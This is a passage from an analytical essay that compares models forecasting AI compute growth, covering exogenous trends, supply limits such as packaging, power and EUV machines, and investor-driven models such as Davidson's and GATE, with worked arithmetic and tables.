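The AI Futures Model, which the group behind AI 2027 released in December 2025, also takes compute as an input. Its modellers specify how much compute the leading developer will have each year and divide it in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. The training share in the spending identity is therefore also set from outside the model.

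The new series grows more slowly than the one in the group's earlier work. AI 2027 projected that the world's compute stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027, and that the leading developer's compute would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year because its share would also rise. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that growth in the new model slows in later years.

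Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029. The yearly growth factor is 2 in 2030 and then falls linearly to 1.25 in 2058. Kwa chose this decline to approximate the AI Futures Model's series after 2030. Compute therefore grows about 550-fold during the 2030s, compared with 14,000-fold if it kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. Cotra's original rate gives 512-fold over ten years, so forecasters who disagree strongly about the 2020s can still assume nearly the same growth for the 2030s.

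Kwa's slowdown depends on the date, not on how much developers have spent, so Kwa's and Cotra's models can agree on the expected path but respond differently to a surprise. If a funding boom doubled the largest developer's compute in 2028 and growth rates stayed the same, its compute on Kwa's path would be twice as high in every later year. In Cotra's model, spending that doubles early reaches the ceiling 2.2 years sooner and then follows the same line as before.

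Kwa uses a single path for compute but a range for most of his other inputs, such as how fast AI takes over research tasks. The compute path still affects the spread of his results. If a simulation needs ten times more compute to reach a milestone, it gets there 2.4 years later when compute grows 2.6 times a year, 3.3 years later at 2 times and more than ten years later at 1.25 times. The AI Futures Project made a similar point about its own model, where slower growth in compute and staff spreads late outcomes over more years. The assumed slowdown can therefore produce a narrow range of near-term dates followed by a long tail, even if the forecaster is no less certain about AI itself.

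Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032, soon after the slowdown in compute growth begins. From the start of 2030 to mid-2032, compute grows about 5.5-fold on his path, whereas it would grow 11-fold at the earlier rate. The slowdown matters much more for forecasts of milestones in the 2040s.

### Can a fixed trend beat a causal model?

A reader who thinks Cotra's growth rate is too low can change one cell of her spreadsheet and see the result, or use other people's numbers, such as those from a forecasting tournament. Readers can also compare each input with later data, although developers' secrecy about training runs makes this harder than it was in 2020.

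Exogenous models have a decent record at short range. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of growth in training compute agreed with its earlier estimate, so extending the old trend would have worked well. Epoch AI also tested its model-count projection on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above each of four compute thresholds in 2024 and was off by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models. But these tests extended the trend in training compute directly, without projecting investment, so they don't show that anyone can predict spending or its ceiling.

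Arguments about causes have done worse in at least one case. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues concluded that the growth in deep learning's demand for computing power was economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. Over the next five years, the compute used in the largest known training run grew 4.3 times a year. They named no date, so they may still be right, but a forecaster who had assumed an early slowdown because of such reasoning would have predicted far too little growth.

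Causal models also need numbers that nobody has measured well. Kwa found that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. Investors' expectations are probably no easier to measure. Errors in an investment equation affect spending, then capabilities, then investment again, while an error in a fixed growth rate stays visible.

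This defence works best for forecasts of a few years and while conditions stay much as they were. Beyond the early 2030s, spending in Cotra's model and the Direct Approach depends on the ceiling, and past trends cannot show where that is because spending on AI has never reached one. Cotra reasoned from megaprojects, and Epoch AI calls its range tentative. Both ceilings are judgements about how much people will eventually be willing to spend, much like those in causal models but with less of the reasoning written down.

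A growth rate set from outside the model also can't respond to revenue, disappointing results or shortages. Most of these models assume that doubling the budget buys twice as much compute, even though in 2026 strong demand came with higher component prices and rents. Epoch AI acknowledges that its scenarios leave out such interactions between investment and hardware. Other models, including Davidson's and *GATE* (2025), calculate investment within the model. In *GATE*, economic growth raises AI investment.

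The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, and that without such success it will take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute. The arithmetic is plausible. If spending stopped growing in 2030 and price-performance improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, compute would grow about 840-fold by 2050. If compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, the same increase would take less than five years.

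A single exogenous path can't represent this argument, because the growth rate after 2029 depends on earnings before 2029. A forecaster can instead write separate paths for the boom and the slowdown and decide how likely each one is, since an average of the two would describe neither.

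## Models built up from factories, power and construction times

A forecaster can also start from what the industry is physically able to make. Every AI chip needs silicon, packaging and memory, and every data centre needs power and a building. Supply-side models project each of these separately and let the scarcest one set the total. For chips, this gives:

new compute = performance per unit of chip area × the smallest chip area that wafers, packaging or memory allow

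Money enters only at the end, as the cost of buying everything that the factories can produce.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In his April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027, Romeo Dean expected performance per unit of chip area to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and the total area of AI chips by a factor of 1.65. Multiplying the two means new compute grows by a factor of 2.23 a year, which he rounded to 2.25.

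To estimate the gain in performance, Dean compared the H100 with Nvidia's Rubin chip, which he expected to be in wide use by 2027. Rubin would be six times as fast but use 2.4 times as much silicon. Performance per unit of area would rise 2.5-fold in three years, or by a factor of about 1.35 a year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
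| Chips made, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| New compute, H100e | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at end of year, H100e | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

The jump in 2027 is partly a product of the scenario, in which AI systems help to design specialised chips. On the normal trend, performance per unit of area would reach 2.2 instead of 2.4, and new compute would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million. The stock forecast therefore depends little on the scenario's assumptions about AI. (Epoch AI later counted about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, close to Dean's 18 million.)

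Dean didn't expect a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, before 2028. In 2023, the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC processed about 2.5 million wafers on its most advanced production lines, enough for 70 million H100-sized chips. AI used about 3% of those wafers. The 25 million chips in the forecast for 2027 would take 36% of the 2023 capacity.

Packaging and memory were scarcer. Advanced packaging connects the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and double capacity every year, but he divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package, which gave growth of about 1.65 times a year. For memory, he started from a forecast by SK Hynix, the largest supplier, that demand would grow 1.6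 times a year, and made the same two adjustments.

The two limits are equal because Dean made the same guesses for both, so neither confirms the other, but the guesses nearly cancel out. If suppliers had met their own plans, new compute would have grown 2.16 times a year. If packaging and memory capacity doubled every year and manufacturing got no harder, it would have grown 2.7 times a year, or about 20-fold over three years instead of 11-fold.

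Dean expected a wafer shortage after 2027 to slow the growth of chip production from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25. If performance per unit of area kept improving at the old rate, the compute added each year would then grow by a factor of 1.69 a year. Starting from 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, the total stock would still double in 2028 and would grow 1.8-fold in 2030.

For the leading company, Dean multiplied the growth of the world's compute stock by the growth in the company's share of it, 1.5 times a year, which gives total growth of about 3.4 times a year. The growth in share rests on how Dean expected companies to behave, not on a physical limit. Dean reasoned that Microsoft and Amazon would build aggressively for OpenAI and Anthropic, while smaller American cloud companies' share of the world's compute would fall from 18% to 9%.

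Dean then calculated the size of each training run by multiplication. For a model that trains from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean assumed that the world has 18 million H100e, and that the leading company has 9% of them and uses 40% of its share for training, or about 650,000 H100e. Running at 30% of peak for eight months, these would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Dean then calculated the cost and the power needed. Building all these data centres would cost $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and they would need 62 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2027. The model does not reduce output if buyers can't raise the money or utilities can't supply the power.

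### Epoch AI's four constraints

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints, including power, would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

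Together, the constraints allowed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about the size that growth of 4 times a year would produce by 2030. Power was likely to become the limit first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of power capacity. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or about 6 gigawatts.

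Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest developer might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, which gives 8 GW, slightly more than the run needs.

AI gets only the capacity that other uses leave over, so a small change in the growth rate of total capacity has a large effect on how much AI can use. The largest developer could use about 3 GW for a training run if total capacity grew 10% a year, and about 16 GW if it grew 20% a year.

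Supply has grown much faster than the utilities' forecasts behind this estimate. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts the capacity of AI data centres worldwide at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Most of that capacity is in the US, where Epoch AI had expected AI to reach 30 GW only in 2030. Epoch AI had called its assumption conservative because it didn't allow for an unusual effort to build more power plants.

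Building new power plants for AI was affordable. Epoch AI estimated that new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of a cluster of H100s, rising to 40% by 2030 because chips were improving faster per dollar than per watt. Delays were a bigger obstacle than cost. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten, and new plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid.

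Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year, limited by packaging and memory. In its median projection, 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It assumed that about 20% of TSMC's advanced wafers would go to AI chips. If all of them did, and packaging and memory kept up, training runs could be roughly ten times larger.

The range for data is wide because compute grows with the square of the dataset. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens for each parameter. Training takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, so under this rule it takes 0.3 × tokens². The roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would support a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI raised its estimate to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by counting images and video as well.

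Latency limits how fast a model can train. A model trains on one batch of data at a time, and each batch has to pass through every layer before the next can start. Larger models have more layers and spend longer passing results between chips. Developers can make the batches bigger, but beyond a certain size this helps little. For training runs limited to about nine months, Epoch AI found that latency would matter only for ones much larger than power and chips would allow.

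Epoch AI also linked some of the inputs to its simulations. In simulations where chip production grows quickly, data-centre power usually does too, because large investments in one would probably come with large investments in the other.

### What changed in 2025

The 2024 study examined what would be possible but left open whether anyone would pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, treats continued growth as the default forecast. It identifies investment as the largest uncertainty, whereas the 2024 study identified data as the most uncertain of its four constraints. Epoch AI thought the technical obstacles could be overcome until 2030, and that spending plans already supported growth until at least 2028.

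Epoch AI now expected the run to use about 10²⁹ FLOP, down from 2 × 10²⁹ a year earlier, and about 10 GW of power, up from 6 GW. Differences in method probably explain much of the change. The earlier figure included gains from 8-bit arithmetic and much longer runs, while the later one extended the past growth in power demand of 2.1 times a year. Epoch AI also no longer expected longer runs to contribute much.

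Data became less of a concern because developers had begun to train models on reasoning problems for which the models generate most of the text themselves. Power at any single site also mattered less because developers were spreading training runs over several data centres.

Epoch AI describes 10²⁹ FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, which implies that those models used 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 had already used about five times that. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030 would take 200-fold growth from Grok 4, or 2.9 times a year. Treating 10²⁹ FLOP as the forecast therefore means assuming a marked slowdown, although Epoch AI expects growth of 4–5 times a year.

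The report also models the world's installed compute as growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, with a single frontier run using about 2.5% of it. If the compute used per run grew by a factor of 4.5 a year and runs didn't get longer, one run would take up 72% of the world's compute after five years.

### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow even if no input ran out. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a system a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion. Few investors would risk that on uncertain returns. Most would rather expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before paying for the next system, which would take longer to build because it is larger.

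| What limits growth | Developer's compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

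From these estimates, Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The table supports this. Between buying chips (about $170 million, taking the geometric mean) and building a new factory, investment rises by 3.2 orders of magnitude and the lead time by four years, or about 1.2 years per order of magnitude. In their caveats, however, Edelman and Ho say the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months", which suggests a main estimate of 8 months rather than a year.

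They applied the rule to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. Without longer lead times, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With them, Edelman and Ho expected it around 2035. The first date is easy to reproduce:

ln(1,000 / 15) / ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

Counting from mid-2025, this puts the $1 trillion cluster in late 2030. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so if each one adds a year of delay, the cluster would arrive 1.8 years later, in 2032.

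The rule gives 2035 only if the delays build up from one step to the next. Suppose OpenAI expands by a factor of 2.2 at a time, each expansion takes a year at first, and none can start until the last one has finished. A factor of 2.2 is 0.342 of a tenfold increase, so each expansion takes 0.342 years longer than the one before. Over 5.33 expansions, treating the change as gradual, the extra time comes to:

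0.342 × 5.33² / 2 ≈ 4.9 years

Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate, so they probably had this kind of calculation in mind. That calculation implies that growth falls from 2.2 times a year to about 1.5 times when OpenAI has $150 billion of compute, and to 1.3 times at $1 trillion. The table shows both versions of the rule.

| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Arrival if the delay counts once | Arrival if delays accumulate |
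|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2032 | 2034 |
| 12 months | 2032 | 2035 |

The choice between the two columns matters more than the choice between 8 and 12 months. Which column applies depends on whether developers wait for the results of one expansion before committing to the next. If they plan several at once, a longer lead time only means starting each one earlier. In practice, projects overlap a good deal. Microsoft has signed large data-centre leases that have not yet begun, and OpenAI has spending plans up to 2030. This suggests a delay closer to two years than to five, although companies could still cancel later projects if early results disappointed.

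Edelman and Ho expected lead times to lengthen enough to slow growth, but they considered several objections. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes one to two years. They accepted that money and political will can shorten lead times, and that developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Robots might also speed up construction, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before its release. Edelman and Ho admitted that they had little evidence on how much time extra money can save.

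They expected Meta's Hyperion site, one of their examples, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after its start. But in mid-2026 Epoch AI forecast that it would be the largest data centre by January 2028.

Spending has also grown faster than they assumed. If delays accumulated from the start, OpenAI's compute would have roughly doubled in the first year, but the company expected its compute bill to triple in 2026, partly because of higher rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This would be a milder slowdown than Edelman and Ho predicted.

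Their argument applies to a developer's whole stock of compute. They thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers put a larger share of their compute into training.

### Lithography, memory and power in 2026

More recent forecasts place the main limit earlier in the supply chain. Advanced chip factories use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto wafers, and only ASML makes the machines that do this. Juijn and colleagues expect a shortage of these machines to slow the growth of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, from about 2.2 times a year in 2026 to 1.25 times a year by 2031. The total would reach about 370 GW.

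The slowdown in computing power would be milder. If chips keep delivering about 1.28 times as much compute per watt each year, 1.25 times as many gigawatts would provide about 1.6 times as much compute.

The slowdown comes largely from work by the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 projected 435 GW for 2030. An earlier draft of *Europe 2031* puts the group's newer estimate at 300 GW and attributes it to a forthcoming scenario, *AI 2030*, which the group does not seem to have published. Juijn and colleagues extended the 300 GW estimate by a year with a logistic curve, which flattens towards a ceiling, and got 373 GW. That is 1.24 times the 300 GW estimate, so the 1.25 figure seems to come from the shape of the curve and not from a count of machines.

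The forecast includes a check based on the number of EUV machines, which it expects to reach about 700 by 2031. These machines could produce 780–870 GW of AI compute from 2026 on if they made nothing else, or 390–430 GW if half of their capacity went to AI. The forecast needs about 343 GW on top of the 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026, so it passes the check in both cases.

But AI's share of EUV capacity may be less than half. According to EnergyNow (2026), the research firm Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the same machines would produce only 234–261 GW by 2031, well short of what the forecast requires. Unless AI takes a much larger share from phones and other products than Enverus expects, growth will slow sooner than in *Europe 2031*.

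Enverus expects annual production of AI chips to rise from about 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18–35 GW. Production would grow by a factor of 1.54 a year (1.47–1.62 across the range). These gigawatt figures are hard to compare with data-centre capacity, because an H100 draws 700 watts alone but about 1,700 with its share of servers and cooling. If Enverus counts only the chips' own power, 25 GW of them would need around 60 GW of data centres. *Europe 2031* has 73 GW added in 2031.

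ASML plans to raise its capacity to build EUV systems by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's investor newsletter, *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. This would increase the number of new machines each year, so the total in use would grow by much less than 30%. Edelman and Ho estimated that a factory upgrade takes about two years from the equipment order to full production, so machines ordered in 2027 would add little compute before 2029.

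For now, other parts of the supply chain seem tighter. Enverus, like Dean and Epoch AI before it, names advanced packaging as the main near-term bottleneck. Memory is probably short as well, since Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan mainly because of memory prices, but high prices alone don't show how much the shortage has reduced chip production. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory came from converting production lines for ordinary memory. Suppliers can't do this indefinitely, and it leaves less ordinary memory for the rest of the server.

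Power may turn out to be a tighter limit than lithography. In *Europe 2031*, Juijn and colleagues checked their total against lithography machines but not against power plants. They put a little under 70% of the world's AI compute in the US by 2031, or about 257 GW. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI gave total US generating capacity as about 1,200 GW and judged that going far beyond 100 GW for AI would take an unprecedented effort. The US took ten years to add 250 GW during the gas boom of the 2000s.

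Supply-side forecasts are most reliable over one or two years, because the factories and most of the equipment already exist or are on order. Further ahead, the limits depend on demand, because a company must commit in 2026 or 2027 to a chip factory that will open in 2031, and will do so only if it expects enough buyers.

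## Models in which investors decide

Some models calculate spending from the returns investors expect. In the simplest version, a company keeps buying compute until it expects the last dollar to earn just enough to cover depreciation and the return its funders require.

Modeling investors' decisions changes how a forecast responds to surprises. Good results raise spending, which pays for more compute, while disappointing results lower it. In the random walk with drift, a shock of 0.3 to log compute leaves compute permanently 1.35 times higher. If each year's extra growth also brings half as much extra growth the next year, the effect builds up to 0.6 in logs, a factor of 1.8.

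### Davidson's wake-up

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how long AI will take to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. His median is about three years, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the funder that published the report. In his model, spending speeds up at "wake-up", when governments, militaries and large technology companies recognise that AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year.

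Before wake-up, Davidson expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, or roughly 2.1 times a year. From 2030 until wake-up, training runs grow only as fast as the world's total compute. After wake-up, two growth rates add up:

growth in spending on the largest run = growth in world spending on compute + growth in the run's share

97% = 22% + 75%

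These are continuous rates, so 97% means spending grows by a factor of e^0.97, or 2.6, each year. Once the run's share reaches its limit, spending grows at only the 22% rate, or by a factor of 1.25 each year.

Davidson assumed that after wake-up, chip factories rather than money would limit world spending. To guess how fast they could expand, he looked at TSMC's revenue growth, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. These suggested midpoints of 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average to about 22%. He called such numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". In one passage he guessed that the run's share would grow tenfold every two years, but the 75% in his total implies tenfold growth every three years.

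The model limits a single run to 10% of the compute that the world could supply in a year, for example 30% of all chips for four months. It also limits world spending on compute to 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion by Davidson's estimate. (The text also mentions 30%, apparently left over from an earlier draft.) Together, the two limits cap spending on one run at 1% of world output, about four times Cotra's ceiling. In most simulations, AI can perform all cognitive tasks before world spending on compute reaches its limit.

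The size of the surge depends mainly on how far the largest run's share can still rise. If the share can rise tenfold, spending on the largest run grows about 20-fold in three years and then slows. If it can rise a hundredfold, spending grows about 390-fold in six years, unless it reaches the ceiling on world spending first. Davidson expected room for a rise of between tenfold and a hundredfold if wake-up came after 2030.

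In this model, price-performance also responds to investment. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has coincided with about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Davidson expected research spending to grow 17% a year after wake-up, which would eventually double FLOP per dollar about every nine months. But new spending is slow to change a total built up over decades, so he estimated that reaching this rate would take more than ten years.

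Wake-up occurs at a fixed level of automation, 6% of cognitive labour. Investors in the model never calculate a return, so they would fund even a company that could not charge for what its AI does. Davidson considers this a significant weakness. He also left out the rise in chip prices that a surge in demand would cause. Such price rises accounted for part of the growth in capex in 2026.

Spending has already grown faster than Davidson expected. He said he would be surprised if world spending grew at a continuous rate of more than 40% a year after wake-up, which is equivalent to 49% annual growth. The capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta grew by 64% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. The comparison is loose, because Davidson was estimating the world's whole output of chips at constant prices, and AI can take over factory capacity from other products.

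With Davidson's own settings, the model predicts that AI able to do virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive in 2040, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 across its simulations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that replacing the outdated inputs with newer data on compute and algorithms moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### GATE's planner

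*GATE* replaces the trigger with a calculation. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and chooses investment so that people get as much as possible out of present and future consumption. In simplified notation, the planner maximises

U(C₀) + βU(C₁) + β²U(C₂) + …

and in each year has to stay within

Y = C + I + Q + R

C is consumption, U is the benefit people get from it, and β is a number below 1 that gives later years less weight. Y is world output, which the planner divides among consumption, ordinary capital such as machines (I), compute (Q), and research on chips and algorithms (R).

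Output depends on what the planner invested earlier:

Y = F(labour of people and AI, capital, fixed resources such as land)

Compute adds to labour in two ways. Training larger models lets AI perform more kinds of task, and running more copies of existing models gets more work done on tasks it can already perform. Both raise output, and the planner can invest part of the gain in more compute. Adjustment costs slow this loop by making rapid expansion of chips, data centres and other capital more expensive.

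The loop is strong even when AI can do only a minority of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE the world economy may grow more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of tasks. Epoch AI's researchers wrote that these results surprised them.

Because the prospective gains are so large, the planner's best choice under the default settings is to invest about $25 trillion immediately. That is well over 10% of world output and more than 30 times what the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026.

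As a rough calculation, suppose full automation would add $100 trillion a year to world output. Bringing it forward by one year is then worth about $100 trillion, so an extra $25 trillion of spending pays for itself if it brings automation forward by more than three months.

Epoch AI's own staff call the $25 trillion figure dubious, and two of the model's assumptions make it hard to accept as a forecast. First, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task. If investors in the example saw only a 10% chance that the spending would have any effect, it would have to bring automation forward by two and a half years to be worthwhile. Second, the planner counts the benefits to everyone. A company that could keep only a tenth of the gain, with the same 10% chance of success, would need to bring automation forward by 25 years to justify the same spending.

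GATE has optional settings for both problems. One makes the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation and updates its beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. The other makes the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research. Neither adds competing companies or lenders who can refuse to lend, so GATE can't show a developer running out of money while its technology is still improving.

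Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the GATE model for Epoch AI. He thought, though he was unsure, that he disagreed with its modelling choices in ways he could not correct by changing the parameters. He also noted that it does not cover how much compute goes to research experiments rather than to training and running models. This matters when deriving the size of training runs from GATE, since experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

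### What companies' spending implies

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work backward from what companies spend to what those companies must expect to earn. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Here z is productivity, K is capital and α is one third. In most years nothing changes, but occasionally a boom multiplies the AI sector's productivity by a fixed factor, b. Companies add capital until the last dollar earns the required return plus depreciation, so in this model the capital they want is proportional to z. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, they want 2.7 times as much capital.

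Wachter and Wachter use the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In 2022 it came to $155 billion, which they assume was just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the five companies had $620 billion of AI capital. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion. This has to cover the jump to the new level of capital, one year's depreciation at the old level and three years' depreciation at the new one:

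2,452 = 620 × (b − 1 + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × b)

Solving for b gives about 2.7. The return investors require cancels out, as long as it stayed the same throughout. But the result does depend on the spending figures, and $1,090 billion of the total is an estimate for 2027, a year for which the companies had given no guidance. The table repeats the calculation with other inputs.

| Inputs | Boom factor |
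|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 |
| 2027 capex no higher than in 2026 | 2.4 |
| Prices 15% higher in 2026 and 2027 | 2.5 |
| Half of 2022 capex unrelated to AI, and the same amount every year after | 4.4 |

(The 15% is the price increase implied by Microsoft's April guidance, applied here to all five companies.)

The result therefore depends more on what counts as AI capital in 2022 than on the uncertainty about 2027. Updating the 2026 figures to the companies' October guidance barely changes the result.

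Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability. This gives three scenarios for 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI share of output | Yearly AI capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
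| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The average gain in GDP, weighted by probability, is 26%. If the chance of a boom were 20% a year instead of 50%, the average would be 12%. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Even the lowest scenario is far above that estimate.

The last column is the most useful for a compute forecast. With no further boom, capex falls by 60% from its 2027 level, even though the first boom was real and the investment paid off, because companies have caught up with the capital they want and only need to replace what wears out. With one further boom, capex surges and then settles about 9% above the 2027 estimate. In the model, yearly spending therefore has a 75% chance of ending up at roughly its 2027 level or lower, despite the large gains in GDP.

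The scenarios also imply very different amounts of power. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the capital in place after 2030 would provide 141, 380 or 1,020 GW. The middle figure is close to the 370 GW that *Europe 2031* projects for 2031. But Wachter and Wachter also cite an estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, at which the same capital would provide only 44, 119 or 319 GW.

The calibration shows what companies would have to believe for their spending to make sense, not whether they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the spending on fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Companies may also be overbuilding because each hopes to win most of the market. Applied to each company separately, the method gives boom factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. If part of the 2024–2027 spending was already a bet on later booms, the first boom could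 have been smaller.

The probability of booms after 2030, about 4% a year, comes from share prices. With dividends at 1.06% of share prices and a discount rate of about 8%, investors must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. The calculation attributes all of this growth to AI booms. Low dividends are weak evidence that investors expect such booms, because many American companies return cash by buying back shares instead.

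Wachter and Wachter also find that uncertainty about booms raises the extra return that shareholders demand by about three percentage points, but their investment calculation leaves this out. Raising the required return from 15% to 18% would reduce the capital that companies want by about 10%.

A forecaster should avoid using the paper's GDP figures to justify a higher path for capex, because those figures are derived from capex.

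### Revenue and outside finance

Investors' expectations are hard to observe, but revenue is easier to track. A developer's compute budget in a given year is:

compute spending = revenue − other costs + outside finance

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in revenue, has $30 billion of it left for compute after other costs, and raises $20 billion from investors. It can spend $50 billion on compute. To triple this the next year, it needs $150 billion. If revenue quadruples and other costs take the same share of it, revenue covers $120 billion and investors have to supply $30 billion. If revenue only doubles, they have to supply $90 billion.

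Forecasters can therefore project spending by extrapolating revenue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* takes Epoch AI's figures for frontier AI companies, about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1 times a year, and works out when revenue would reach $100 trillion:

ln(100,000 / 20) / ln 4.1 ≈ 6.0 years

That is around the end of 2031, when AI revenue would equal about 85% of today's world output. The AI Futures Project gives this result some weight but not much, because every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off and revenue trends change often. It is also unclear how much revenue would show that AI can do most human work. The group prefers to model what drives revenue, such as the capabilities of AI systems.

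Revenue has so far kept up with the extrapolation. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They also scale recent sales up to a full year, so they overstate what a fast-growing company earned in the past twelve months. Growth of 4.1 times a year from $20 billion would give about $58 billion by the end of September, less than OpenAI's reported figure alone.

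Starting from OpenAI's $70 billion hardly changes the date when revenue would reach $100 trillion, which stays in late 2031. The growth rate matters much more. The date would be 2033 if revenue tripled each year and 2037 if it doubled.

Revenue and compute also depend on each other. Developers need chips to serve customers, so a shortage of compute limits revenue, and some past revenue growth came from having more chips. A forecaster who extrapolates revenue to estimate how much compute developers can buy has therefore already assumed that the compute will be available.

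### Nesov's funding limit

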